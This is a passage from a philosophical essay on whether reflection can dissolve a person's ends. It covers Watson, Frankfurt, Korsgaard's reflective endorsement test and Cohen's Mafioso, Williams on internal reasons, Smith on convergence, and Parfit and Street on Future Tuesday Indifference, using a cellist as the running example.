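The philosopher David Velleman turned Watson's objection against Watson's own view. If a person can be alienated from her second-order desires, she can be alienated from her values too. Suppose the cellist judges that practising is the best use of her evening and could defend this judgement to anyone. She might still feel that the judgement, though correct, has nothing to do with her. It is then hard to see why the judgement represents her point of view any more than her desire to watch television does.

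Velleman argues that a person can reject anything she can review, so nothing that comes up for review can be what makes her the one who does the reviewing. He looks instead for a motive she could not reject without ceasing to be an agent, and suggests the desire to act in accordance with reasons, meaning the desire to do what makes sense to her. But someone can lose interest in acting for the best reasons and still be an agent, since she might knowingly settle for a second-best reason. It is more plausible that every agent has the bare desire to act for some reason or other, but that desire would not help her choose between practice and television, because she has a reason for each.

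Watson's account can answer much of the objection. He allows that a person can step back from any particular value, provided she does so from the standpoint of her other values. The cellist who treats her own judgement like an aunt's advice may have other values that she does stand behind, or she may not hold the judgement as sincerely as she thinks. The objection is harder to answer if she is cold towards everything she judges good. Watson can say that she has then lost her standpoint, but she would still be making evaluative judgements, which on his definition should give her one.

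Piper makes a similar point about action. She argues that if reason and desire are independent sources of motivation, it is an open question which of them a person identifies with on a given occasion. When someone acts on a desire that her reason disapproves of, the desire expresses her self for the time being, and "so much the worse" for reason. Watson's answer is that a person's desire to watch television involves no opinion about what is good, whereas her judgement that she should practise is an opinion about what to do with her evening, including what to do about that desire. This difference is a reason to treat the judgement as her point of view, but it does not guarantee that she will feel that it is her own.

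In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that people can be wholly behind things they do not judge best. The cellist might stay out dancing until four the night before a concert, knowing that she ought to be asleep. She isn't weak or compelled, and she would do it again. By Watson's 1975 account, the dancing did not come from her standpoint, which is hard to believe because she enjoys it so much.

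The admission means that where a person stands can differ from what she judges best, all things considered. It is less of a problem for the idea that she must see some worth in what she values, since the cellist presumably thinks that dancing until four is splendid, only not that night. A person who was wholly behind something in which she saw no good at all would be a much more serious counterexample. The parents Frankfurt describes do not quite fit that description, because although their love may not rest on their children's merits, few of them would say that their children are worth nothing.

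### Values as desires joined to beliefs

Sayre-McCord and Smith argue that a person values something when she both desires it and believes that it is good or desirable. Smith had earlier argued that the belief alone was enough, a view he gives up here. On their account, the cellist who judges practice to be best but has no desire to do it does not value it, which avoids the problem her case poses for Watson's original theory. The account also does not require her to think that what she values is best, so she can value dancing until four.

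They defend the belief component as follows. Suppose that believing something desirable means believing that one's desire for it would survive experience, information and reflection. Now take a person who has a desire and also wants to act on it, as Frankfurt requires, but who thinks that one or both of these desires would not survive if she thought the matter through. It is hard to accept that she values the thing she desires. If they are right, anyone who values something is committed to expecting that her desire for it would survive. Once she becomes convinced that it would not, she stops valuing the thing, even if she still desires it.

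Michael Bratman proposes that a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order policy of treating it as giving her reasons, whether or not she believes that it does. Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether she could keep such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason. If she could, they see nothing in the policy that makes the desire hers in any important sense. If she could not, having the policy amounts to having the belief.

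They distinguish what a person values from which desires characterise her, and they judge the latter by how stable the desires are. Someone might want equally strongly to watch late-night films and to play the guitar, yet find that a little reflection weakens the first desire and leaves the second untouched. They call the stable desire robust and say that it is hers, whether or not she approves of it. An alcoholic may sincerely wish to be free of her desire to drink, yet that desire may be so central to who she is that she could disown it only by being dishonest.

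But a desire's stability doesn't show whether it is any good. A desire may be robust because the person has thought hard and found many connected reasons for it, or because an addiction or a childhood trauma keeps any information from having its proper effect. Instability is just as ambiguous. They describe a student who comes home from college every few months with new convictions, first a vegetarian and a socialist, then a vegan and a communist, and eventually a meat-eating libertarian. She may be responding sensibly to a run of good challenges. So when an end survives years of reflection, we do not yet know whether the person found good reasons to keep it or whether it was never really open to revision.

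Sayre-McCord and Smith's discussion of Huckleberry Finn raises a different worry about Watson's theory. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is wrong. On Watson's account, Huck's action does not come from his values, so it looks like a failure of free agency. Sayre-McCord and Smith think Huck acts freely, because in helping Jim he responds to ample evidence of their common humanity. They think he lacks autonomy, which requires a person to act on her values and requires those values to respond to the reasons she has. If Huck followed Watson's procedure and examined his sympathy for Jim, in a cool moment, from the standpoint of the principles he could articulate, he might well disclaim it, even though it is the best thing in him.

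### What makes an end defensible

Huck's case raises the question of how a person's values can themselves be judged. Piper takes this up in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of the same book. If reason only works out how to achieve the ends a person happens to desire, she argues, then nobody can rationally criticise or justify those ends, or revise them in the light of a better conception of the good. She examines Frankfurt's and Watson's views as attempts to solve this problem and concludes that neither succeeds.

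On Watson's view, an agent's values stop the regress because they define a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life". If an end is defensible, nobody needs to keep asking why the person holds it. But Piper points out that calling an end defensible does not make it so, and that Watson does not say what "good" means or to whom a life must be defensible. She imagines someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon. This person might, in a cool moment, describe evenings of howling as the core of a good life, and we would still be entitled to doubt it. She concludes that unless Watson can give persuasive reasons for holding some values and not others, he has only moved the regress from desires to values.

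A defender of Watson can reply that he was explaining what it is to have values, and that which values are correct is a separate question. The howler does value howling, however strange we find it. This is a fair answer if we are asking only what has authority in the agent's own eyes. She sees howling as worthwhile, so she takes herself to have a reason to do it, and she could lose that reason only by changing her mind. But it also means that how many of her ends she can dissolve by reflection depends on the standards she brings to it. If everything else she values fits with howling, she can examine it as often as she likes and find no reason to disclaim it.

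## Korsgaard's test of whether an impulse can be a reason

Piper complained that Watson gives us no way to tell a defensible end from howling at the moon. Korsgaard thinks we have a way, and that anyone who reflects already uses it. She presented it in her 1992 lectures and developed it in a longer book version, published in 1996 with comments by G. A. Cohen, Raymond Geuss, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams. Unlike Watson, she also wants to show that a person who values anything, even howling, has to value human beings.

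### Stepping back from an impulse

At nine in the evening the cellist wants to stay on the sofa. As long as she steps back and considers this wish, she needs a reason to stay or to get up. Korsgaard uses this need to explain what the word "reason" means. We need reasons because our impulses might fail when we examine them, and we have a reason when an impulse passes. A reason is a kind of "reflective success". Korsgaard finds the same meaning in the exclamations "Good!" and "Right!", since someone who answers a proposal that way is satisfied and ready to act on it.

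This does not tell the cellist how to decide. A moral realist, who believes in facts about value that do not depend on us, might tell her to see whether rest is worth having. Korsgaard replies that we believe in such facts only because we are already confident of the values they are meant to support. The cellist might instead value rest for the sake of something else, such as playing well on Saturday, but then she has to ask why that is worth caring about, and the regress that troubled Frankfurt and Watson begins again.

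Korsgaard takes her solution from Immanuel Kant. A person who is deliberating has to think of herself as free, because she has to choose whether to act on her desire to rest. She chooses for a reason, and reasons are general, so if tiredness is a good enough reason to skip practice tonight, it is good enough on any similar night. A free will therefore needs a principle, or law, and it cannot take one from outside without ceasing to be free. All we can say in advance about this law is that it must be a law. Kant's categorical imperative requires no more than that a person act only on a maxim she could will to be a law. A maxim joins an act to the end for which she does it, as in "I will skip practice in order to rest".

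Nagel (1996) questions these moves in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, one of the comments on the lectures. He asks why the reflecting self must decide anything, when it could simply watch what the unreflective self believes and does. We can observe many facts about ourselves, such as our mortality, without having to make a decision about them. He also asks why, if the reflecting self does decide, it must look for reasons, which are general.

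Korsgaard can answer the first question from the point of view of the person deliberating. An observer may see the cellist's strongest desire win, but the cellist cannot decide how to spend her evening by waiting to find out which desire is strongest, because while she waits she is staying on the sofa. To the second question, Korsgaard would answer that the self that acts cannot exist only for a moment, so nobody can have a reason just now and never again. This answer is less convincing, because the cellist could act on a whim tonight without supposing that such whims are always reasons. Korsgaard would reply that the cellist has then made it her principle to act on the desire of the moment, which is still a principle, though a poor one.

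### Practical identity

Even the principle of following each desire as it comes counts as a law, so the categorical imperative by itself rules out very little. Korsgaard distinguishes it from the moral law, though Kant treated the two as the same. The moral law allows a person to act only on maxims that every rational being could accept as shared rules for cooperating with the rest. A person whose law is to follow each desire behaves like one of Frankfurt's wantons, and a person whose law covers the interests of her whole life is some kind of egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law.

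Which of these laws a person adopts depends on how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking, rather than a scientific theory of what she is. Most people have a jumble of such descriptions. The cellist is a musician, a sister and a friend, and each of these identities gives her reasons to do some things and obligations not to do others.

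In Korsgaard's test, someone who has an impulse states it as a maxim and asks whether a person with her practical identity could will that maxim as a law. If so, the impulse is a reason. If not, she must reject it, and Korsgaard holds that obligation comes from this rejection. When the identity is one of those that matter most to her, the obligation is unconditional. If she violated it, she would lose the description under which she found her life worth living, which Korsgaard says would be as bad as death or worse.

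Cohen thought Korsgaard greatly exaggerated the connection between obligation and the loss of identity. In a passage quoted by Downing, in *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations*, he says that he could give nothing to the distant dying people who trouble his conscience and still be himself in every sense that matters. He would feel bad about it, and might even think that such selfishness was typical of him. Downing answers that a man who is annoyed at his own selfishness is judging himself by a standard he does identify with. This answer preserves the link between obligation and identity, but it makes the loss much milder than death, since people regularly break obligations they accept and still recognise themselves.

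### Three maxims about a weapon

Whether a person can will a maxim as a law depends, for Korsgaard, on how its parts fit together. She borrows this idea from Aristotle, who held that the form of a thing is the arrangement of parts that lets it do its job. Walls and a roof make a house when a builder joins them so as to keep the weather out. The parts of a maxim are the act and the end, and she illustrates the point with an example from Plato. Suppose I have a weapon of my own and another that belongs to you. I might act on any of these maxims:

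1. I will keep my weapon because I want it.
2. I will keep your weapon because I want it.
3. I will keep your weapon because you have gone mad and might hurt someone.

Korsgaard judges the first and third good and the second bad. The second is bad because I do that act for that end. The act alone can't make it bad, since I do the same thing in the third, and the end alone can't either, since I have the same end in the first.

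Kant's discussion of false promises suggests why I could not will the second maxim as a law. Suppose you lent me the weapon. If everyone kept borrowed weapons whenever they wanted them, nobody would lend any, so my plan works only because other people do not follow that law. Everyone could follow the third maxim without ending lending, and most owners would be glad of it once they recovered their sanity.

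This reasoning assumes that my law covers everyone who lends and borrows. A bandit who thinks he answers only to his own band might, without that difficulty, will that its members keep whatever they get from outsiders. Korsgaard acknowledges that her account is still partly relativist at this stage, because what can serve as a law depends on how people think of their identities.

### The lawyer and the second will

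Korsgaard developed this test from Hume, who grounded morality in human sentiments and then asked whether those sentiments survive reflection, including the moral sense's reflection on itself. She argues, using the case of a lawyer, that he applied the question too narrowly.

A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, she finds a more recent, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she has studied Hume and believes his explanation that she disapproves of unjust acts because acts of that kind tend to bring down the system of justice. She also knows that this act, done in secret, won't have that effect and will bring money to people who need it. Her disapproval therefore seems to her poorly grounded,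 and she may set it aside or, if it will not go away, resist it.

Hume could reply that the lawyer would hate herself afterwards. Korsgaard calls this the wrong kind of defence. Self-hatred might be strong enough to stop her, but she would still think she had no good reason to stop, and would cure herself of the feeling if she could. In Butler's terms, her disapproval would keep its power but lose its authority.

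She now thinks she should suppress the will because doing so would be useful. But she follows Hume, so she does not believe that usefulness is a reason in itself. The thought of it merely moves her, as the thought of injustice did before, and she can ask whether this inclination too is really a reason. Korsgaard sees nothing to stop her from continuing to ask. So each person has to apply the test to each motive as it arises, and Korsgaard concludes that doing so is "morality itself". The test cannot be only a philosopher's way of approving human nature as a whole.

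Korsgaard notes that the lawyer's first step depends on Hume's view that our moral feelings follow general rules that do not hold in every case. A person with a different account of why she condemns injustice might find that her condemnation survived reflection. The lawyer could also apply Korsgaard's own test by asking whether, as a lawyer, she could will a law that lawyers suppress valid wills whenever they prefer the earlier heirs. She could not, because nobody would trust lawyers with wills under that law.

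### Changing who one is

The lawyer's answer depends on her thinking of herself as a lawyer, but Korsgaard does not treat practical identities as fixed. A knight who duels over an insult identifies himself with his reputation, and someone who fears sin identifies herself with her soul as it appears to God. These conceptions helped to make up particular social worlds, and Williams suggested judging them by whether people flourish in those worlds. Korsgaard finds this plausible for "masculine" and "feminine". People who have turned against these ideals stop using the words and say that the ideals stunted everybody's growth. They rarely argue that the ideals are false.

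Korsgaard's main example is a communitarian, a critic of liberalism who thinks people need to see themselves as members of particular communities, with ties to particular people and traditions. If he persuades himself of this by argument, he believes something about all human beings, and so he has a universal identity as an animal that needs to live in community. She argues that his own ties keep their authority for him only if he values this identity too. He does, since he pleads with other people not to let their lives become meaningless, and he thinks it matters that human beings get what they need.

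The communitarian's ties survive, but he now has a different reason for them. If he values his village because people need a community, he must admit that other communities could meet the same need. Frankfurt's lover, who will accept no substitute, would be unlikely to describe his love this way. The communitarian might answer that people need to love one community for its own sake, so he can meet that need only by not thinking about substitutes.

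O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the resources people use to criticize their practical identities. O'Shea thinks this divides her account between rigorism and voluntarism, and leaves self-legislation arbitrary. If the knight can judge his code by a strict standard that holds whatever he identifies with, the standard doesn't seem to come from any of his identities. If he has only the standards he has adopted, he can apparently escape criticism by adopting others. Korsgaard hopes to avoid both results by finding an identity that nobody chooses and everyone has to endorse.

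### Valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard begins from an argument of Kant's. When a person chooses something, she must regard it as good. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant denies that this goodness was in the object all along. We take things to be important because they are important to us, and Kant concluded that we must therefore take ourselves to be important, so every choice implies that humanity has value.

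Korsgaard recasts the argument in terms of practical identity. Human beings are reflective, so they need reasons to act, and they get reasons only from identities they value. Anyone who follows the argument this far learns that she is an animal that needs a practical identity. Unlike being a cellist or a citizen, this is simply true of her, and she cannot give it up. She can still ask whether it matters what such animals do. Korsgaard thinks she has to say yes, because if she said no, none of her identities would have any authority, she would have no reasons, and as a reflective being she could not act at all. So she must endorse her own humanity.

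That does not yet give her a reason to care about anyone else. Korsgaard agrees with critics that consistency is not enough. If my humanity makes my desires into reasons for me, consistency requires me to grant that yours does the same for you, but we could still be "eternally at odds". She argues further that reasons, like the meanings of words, are not private. When a student asks to see a teacher, the teacher proposes three o'clock tomorrow and the student agrees, Korsgaard thinks the two have reasoned together towards one decision. On the egoist's account, each consulted only private reasons and then announced the result.

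In a harsher case, you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise you would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. You would think this because you are someone, and I am someone too. Korsgaard says you can ignore me only by hearing my words as noise, which is nearly impossible if you know the language.

On Korsgaard's view, reflection can undermine any of the cellist's particular identities. If she finds that she cannot endorse being a musician, or being the dutiful daughter who took up the instrument, the reasons that came from that identity lose their authority. But she cannot dissolve all her ends this way, because rejecting any of them means acting on a reason, and in acting on a reason she values her own humanity. Korsgaard therefore thinks one end must always stay, whereas Watson thought an agent must keep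 some standpoint but could in principle replace every end in it.

Korsgaard does not predict that reflection will dissolve an agent's contingent identities. In a footnote to the lectures, she says that more fundamental laws can conflict with less fundamental ones and need not always override them. In her reply to the 1996 comments, in a passage that Downing quotes, she says that a person can either embrace or passively endure what is contingent about herself, and that the mature attitude is to embrace it. So a cellist who finds that she might easily have been a painter can go on playing wholeheartedly.

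### The honourable Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection is about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He does not care about relieving suffering because it is suffering, or about keeping promises because they are promises. When the code demands something terrible and he would rather run, he makes himself go through with it, much as other people make themselves keep a hard promise. He steps back from his fear, asks whether it gives him a reason to run, and concludes that it does not, because a man with his identity could not will the maxim of running away. He seems to have done everything Korsgaard requires, and to have an obligation to commit murder.

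Cohen also argues, in remarks that Downing quotes, that no believable general account of practical identity would always rank loyalty to principles above loyalty to particular people or groups. His own identity included being Jewish and a Fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, and the Mafioso could likewise say that his includes belonging to his family.

In her reply to Cohen, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, since he endorses his code and endorsement creates obligations. But she adds that reflection has a rule of its own, which is to continue until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the Mafioso asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would lead him to value humanity in other people, and then he would have to give up being a Mafioso.

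*Deep Reflection* centres its defence of Korsgaard on inadequate reflection. It argues that Cohen, and Velleman, who discussed the Mafioso after him, both overlook the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action. It also argues that Velleman reads Korsgaard's view as concessive because he confuses his own theory of agency with hers. Still, her reply to Cohen does concede that the code binds the Mafioso until he reflects further.

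The reply also raises a problem about blame. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, cites Hannah Ginsborg's objection that Korsgaard treats actions done for reasons that come from non-moral identities as not free. If the Mafioso is not fully free when he kills for honour, it is harder to say that he is fully to blame. Korsgaard could answer that he is to blame for not thinking harder, but few people would consider that his main fault.

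The weakest step in the reply is probably the one from the Mafioso's own humanity to other people's. He may admit that his code matters because he matters, and still see no reason to spare a rival. He can understand the rival's pleas, but a chess player also understands why her opponent wants her queen, and that gives her no reason to give it up. Korsgaard can reply that the players have agreed to compete, whereas the rival has agreed to nothing. She claims only that we automatically consider other people's demands, as we do our own inclinations, and that we may decide the demands are outweighed. This seems true, since even the Mafioso probably has to harden himself against the pleading, but it doesn't show that a man who considers the plea and rejects it has made a mistake in his reflection.

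It is also unclear how anyone could discover that Korsgaard was wrong about the Mafioso. If he thinks for thirty years and dies a contented Mafioso, she can say that he stopped too early, just as Frankfurt can say that an end which fails under scrutiny was never one the person could not help caring about. But Korsgaard has an independent test of whether he stopped too early, which is whether he left a question unanswered, and we could ask him which questions he had considered. Her claim therefore depends on whether her argument for the value of humanity is sound.

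### An authority that may not be questioned

Bagnoli reports Barandalla and Ridge's objection to that argument. They deny that humanity must be valuable merely because nobody could value anything without it. Nobody could value anything without oxygen either, and we do not conclude that oxygen is worth caring about for its own sake.

Korsgaard has since given up the general principle that whatever makes all value possible must itself be valuable. As Bagnoli explains, Korsgaard claims only, in a 2021 paper, that valuing anything else presupposes valuing ourselves. When we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. Oxygen is not a counterexample to this more modest claim, since the cellist doesn't express any view of oxygen by choosing to practise.

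Korsgaard's argument still relies on a claim that a realist would reject, that things matter because they matter to us. If the cellist believes that the Bach suites would be magnificent whatever she wanted, she can explain why playing them is worthwhile without mentioning her own importance. Unless she is first persuaded otherwise, the argument doesn't apply to her. Suikkanen's case of the man about to attack a stranger is a problem for Korsgaard here, as it was for Frankfurt, because there seems to be a reason that does not depend on anything the man cares about.

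Even if the cellist accepts the argument that she must value her humanity to act for reasons, she can still ask why she should care about acting for reasons. Kant had a similar worry. On Korsgaard's reading in *How We Can Be Free* (2024), he never doubted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason, but he questioned how it can be normative for us because he wondered how reason alone could motivate anyone.

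Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, presents Paul Guyer's version of the question. On Guyer's reading, Korsgaard tells people to do certain things because rational agency requires it. If someone asks why she should be a rational agent, Korsgaard must either keep giving reasons forever or say that rational agency is simply valuable. The second answer relies on a basic value that no one's endorsement created, which Korsgaard set out to avoid. Erkan proposes to save the objective value of autonomous choice by revising Korsgaard's conception of autonomy into a "weak substantive, relational view". A relational account makes a person's autonomy depend partly on her relations with others, so it might narrow the gap between valuing oneself and valuing them. It is less clear how it would answer someone who asks why she should care about being autonomous.

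In David Enoch's version of the challenge, which Bagnoli also discusses, a "shmagent" does something very like acting but has no interest in meeting Korsgaard's standards for being an agent. If someone tells him that he is failing as an agent, he can agree and carry on. The usual reply is that anyone who raises this challenge while deliberating is already an agent, because in asking for a reason to be one he is doing what he claims not to care about.

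This reply seems to succeed against a person who argues, but it leaves a conflict between two of Korsgaard's commitments. She needs an ultimate source of reasons that nobody can coherently question, or the regress never ends. She also holds that free people count nothing as a reason until they have reflected on it and endorsed it. If the authority of humanity is beyond question, at least one thing binds the cellist whether or not she endorses it. If that authority depends on her endorsement, she can ask what the endorsement rests on, just as the lawyer asked about usefulness.

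Korsgaard answers that endorsing one's humanity is both necessary and one's own act, since a person who refused could not act at all. A student who follows a proof likewise cannot help accepting the conclusion, yet she accepts it for herself. But she accepts it because the proof shows it to be true, whereas the cellist has learned only that she can't do without valuing her humanity, which would be so even if humanity had no value. The cellist may have to trust that it does, and Frankfurt similarly tells people to have confidence in what they cannot help caring about.

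Korsgaard concludes only that humanity must have value if there are any reasons for action. Someone in a deep depression who sees no point in doing anything can therefore reply that there are no reasons, without contradicting this conclusion. Korsgaard can answer that if this person gets up and makes tea, she has taken something to be worth doing.

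## What values are judged by, and where the questioning stops

A person can find fault with one of her ends only if she has a standard to judge it by. When the cellist decided that her playing was a way of showing off, she relied on her honesty and her low opinion of showing off. Someone who lacked both would have heard the same criticism and gone on playing. So how many of a person's ends reflection can dissolve depends on what she can appeal to and whether she reaches something she cannot question.

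Frankfurt thinks the cellist can appeal only to other things she cares about. He goes further and denies that recognising something's value settles whether to care about it. The cellist may agree that mountaineering and Sanskrit are valuable and reasonably take no interest in either, because they don't fit into her life. Even a person who knew exactly what morality requires would have to decide how much to care about obeying it.

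Frankfurt argues that an agent's ends are not up to her, because her deepest cares are outside her control. He thinks this is the only kind of objectivity that ends can have.

### Existing motives, with the errors taken out

Bernard Williams also starts from what a person already wants, but he doesn't assume that any of it is fixed. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he asks what makes it true that someone has a reason to do something. On the "internal" interpretation, she has a reason only if the action would serve some motive of hers, while on the "external" interpretation she can have one whatever her motives are. Williams calls all of a person's motives together her subjective motivational set, or S. It includes desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which has to be selfish.

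Not every motive a person has gives her a reason to act. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his belief explains why, but Williams says he had no reason to drink it. A motive gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve it. People can therefore be mistaken about their reasons and can have reasons they don't know about.

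So far this is close to Hume, but Williams has a broader idea of deliberation. Besides looking for means to an end, a person can fit two projects into her life by planning them for different times, or decide which of two conflicting projects matters more to her. If she wants an entertaining evening, she can work out what would count as one. She can also use her imagination. Suppose the cellist longs to join a touring orchestra. She has no false beliefs about touring, but she has never pictured nine months of hotel rooms, and when she does, she no longer wants to join. Imagination can also give her new desires.

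Williams thus allows deliberation to remove motives from S and add new ones. But if the cellist has no false beliefs about playing, knows what it costs her and still loves it after thinking it through, then on his account she has no reason to give it up. The same would be true of someone who loved howling at the moon.

Williams considers a person who needs medicine but has no interest in taking it because he doesn't care about his health. If his indifference rests on no false belief, and he could not come to care about his health by deliberating from anything he does want, then in the internal sense he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams stresses that we rarely know that these conditions hold. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we usually think that at some level he wants to be well.

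### The argument against external reasons

Williams's main example of an external claim comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Even if his family learned that no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist, they would still say there was a reason for him to do so.

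Williams argues that such claims are probably all false. He starts from the principle that if something is a reason for acting, people must sometimes act for that reason, so it must be able to explain what they do. The family's claim is supposed to be true even though Owen has no inclination to enlist, so its truth alone could not explain his enlisting. His coming to believe the claim might explain it. But once he believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he has a motive to do so, and the internal claim is true of him too.

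Anything distinctive about the external claim must therefore lie in how Owen comes to believe it. Williams thinks the family would have to mean that Owen would become motivated if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he began with. But Owen would have to reach the new motive rationally without reasoning from any of his old ones, because if he could reason from an old one, the reason would already have been internal.

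Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, claims that everyone has misunderstood this argument and that it is perplexingly weak on the standard interpretations. As I have set it out, the last step looks the most doubtful, because someone who believes in external reasons will deny that rational change has to start from an existing motive. She may think Owen could simply come to see that honour matters, as people sometimes come to hear what is good in music that used to bore them. Williams can fairly ask what would make this change rational and not just a conversion. The question is hard, but his opponent's failure to answer it would not show that there are no external reasons.

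### What every rational person would want

Michael Smith accepts that a person's reasons depend on what she would want after correcting her errors, but he denies that this depends on the desires she started with. In The Moral Problem (1994), he holds that she has a reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, that is, if she had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones and deliberated correctly.

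The advice has to suit the person as she is. Smith illustrates this with Watson's squash player, who wants to hit his opponent with his racquet. A fully rational version of the player would feel no such anger and could walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried that, he might lash out, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

For Smith, deliberating correctly includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified. Someone who wants to help several particular people may come to want to help people in general, because the general desire makes sense of the specific ones. Smith believes that if people did this thoroughly, they would all agree on what to want in any given circumstances. He counts a person's tastes among her circumstances, so fully rational people would agree that someone with the cellist's love of music and her kind of life should play the cello,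 not that everyone should.

Smith thinks there are no reasons for action at all unless fully rational people would agree on what to do. Suppose two such people considered the cellist's situation and gave opposite advice only because they had begun with different desires. Smith thinks she would have to regard either piece of advice as arbitrary, and he doesn't see how an arbitrary fact about someone's starting point could make anything worth doing.

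This makes his view much riskier than Williams's. If people would converge, enough reflection would remove every end that they could not all endorse for someone in the position of the person who has it. If they would not converge, none of the cellist's ends gives her a reason. If she came to believe this, she could go on wanting to play but could not think it worthwhile in Watson's sense.

Smith takes encouragement from moral arguments that have ended in wide agreement, such as the one over slavery. This is some evidence, but the people who came to agree were human beings with similar needs and much shared history, so we can learn little from their agreement about whether every possible rational agent would agree. Frankfurt's lover of misery might reason as well as anyone and have perfectly consistent desires.

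### Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. His *Normativity* begins with a story told by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, so one can always ask whose concern it is. The young man, like nearly everyone, was concerned about several things, so Hare told him that he could not sincerely say that nothing matters, and the next morning the guest ate a hearty breakfast.

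Parfit thinks Hare answered the wrong question, because the guest already knew that he cared about things and doubted whether any of them was worth caring about. Parfit would have reminded him that some things, such as suffering, really do matter.

Hare claimed not to understand what this adds. When an objectivist says she has a moral intuition that an act is wrong, and a subjectivist says he has an attitude of disapproval, Hare thought they were both describing the experience we all have when we think something wrong. Parfit replies that the objectivist is talking about what she believes when she has that experience. Two people may feel equally sure that it is about to rain, but whether it rains doesn't depend on how they feel.

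On Parfit's view, a person could be wrong about everything she cares about. Parfit could accept Watson's point that she cannot reject all her values at once and still hold that all of them are mistaken. Reflection might also give a person ends. Hare's treatment depended on his guest caring about something, but Parfit could tell a person who had stopped caring about anything that she still had a reason to prevent suffering.

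However, we can't infer from the existence of such reasons how likely anyone is to notice them. Frankfurt complains that people who believe in them usually don't explain clearly how we become aware of them. Without that explanation, we can say that an end ought to dissolve under reflection, but we can't predict that it will.

### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

In his 1984 book Reasons and Persons, Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows beforehand that it will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the names of the days are a convention. His indifference does not rest on any belief that might justify it.

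Most people think he is making a terrible mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake is without Parfit's view. The man has no false belief that Williams could correct. Vividly imagining next Tuesday might make him care, but if it didn't, Williams would have to say that he has no reason to choose Wednesday. Frankfurt holds that human beings cannot help caring about being free of chronic suffering, so he might say that the man's will is deformed while denying that the man has overlooked anything.

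Smith is better placed, because the man already cares about pain on six days of the week and knows that pain feels the same on Tuesdays, so his desires would be more unified if he cared about pain on Tuesdays too. The man could answer that his desires are already consistent, and Smith would then have to show that rationality also requires unity. Parfit needs no such argument, because he thinks that what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it on any day.

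The American philosopher Sharon Street defends the man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own values and what follows from them, so someone strange but perfectly coherent makes no mistake. She argues by imagining the man in detail. Richard Chappell's 2009 blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* sets out the two interpretations she distinguishes.

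On one interpretation, which fits Parfit's description, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he cheerfully books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes he is horrified and tries to cancel it. The man on other days is then in conflict with the man on Tuesdays, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. His choice may look wrong because it makes this other self suffer.

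On the other interpretation, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays too. Street calls this character Indy. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If he is calm throughout the operation, he does not suffer in the ordinary way, and his choice to have it on a Tuesday no longer seems obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy is the wrong test case, and that we should consider a man whose mind works the same way every day and who is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference may therefore be a sensible one for having pain when it bothers him least. Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that may also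 make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

I think Chappell is right that Indy's calm explains why he seems reasonable. But Chappell's own case partly brings back the conflict in Street's first interpretation. A man who believes it is Wednesday will want the suffering to stop, so his earlier self has arranged to hurt and deceive him. Street could say that this is what we find disturbing. To remove the conflict, we would have to imagine that he suffers fully, knows it is Tuesday and still doesn't object. But it is not clear that someone who doesn't object to an experience is suffering intensely.

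Street's general claim also has to cover cases in which other people suffer. Allan Gibbard imagined the Roman emperor Caligula with ideally coherent values and the aim of making others suffer. On Street's view, this Caligula has reason to torture people, though everyone else has good reason to stop him. We cannot explain away our reaction to him by saying that nobody really suffers. Like Suikkanen's attacker, he makes it harder to believe that a person's reasons come only from his own values.

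If Caligula's values already fit together and he has all the relevant facts, thinking longer would not change his values, whether or not he is mistaken. Frankfurt, Williams and Street all allow for such a person, as does Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Smith has to deny that Caligula could be fully rational, or give up his claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

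### Korsgaard and Frankfurt on whether caring commits us to others

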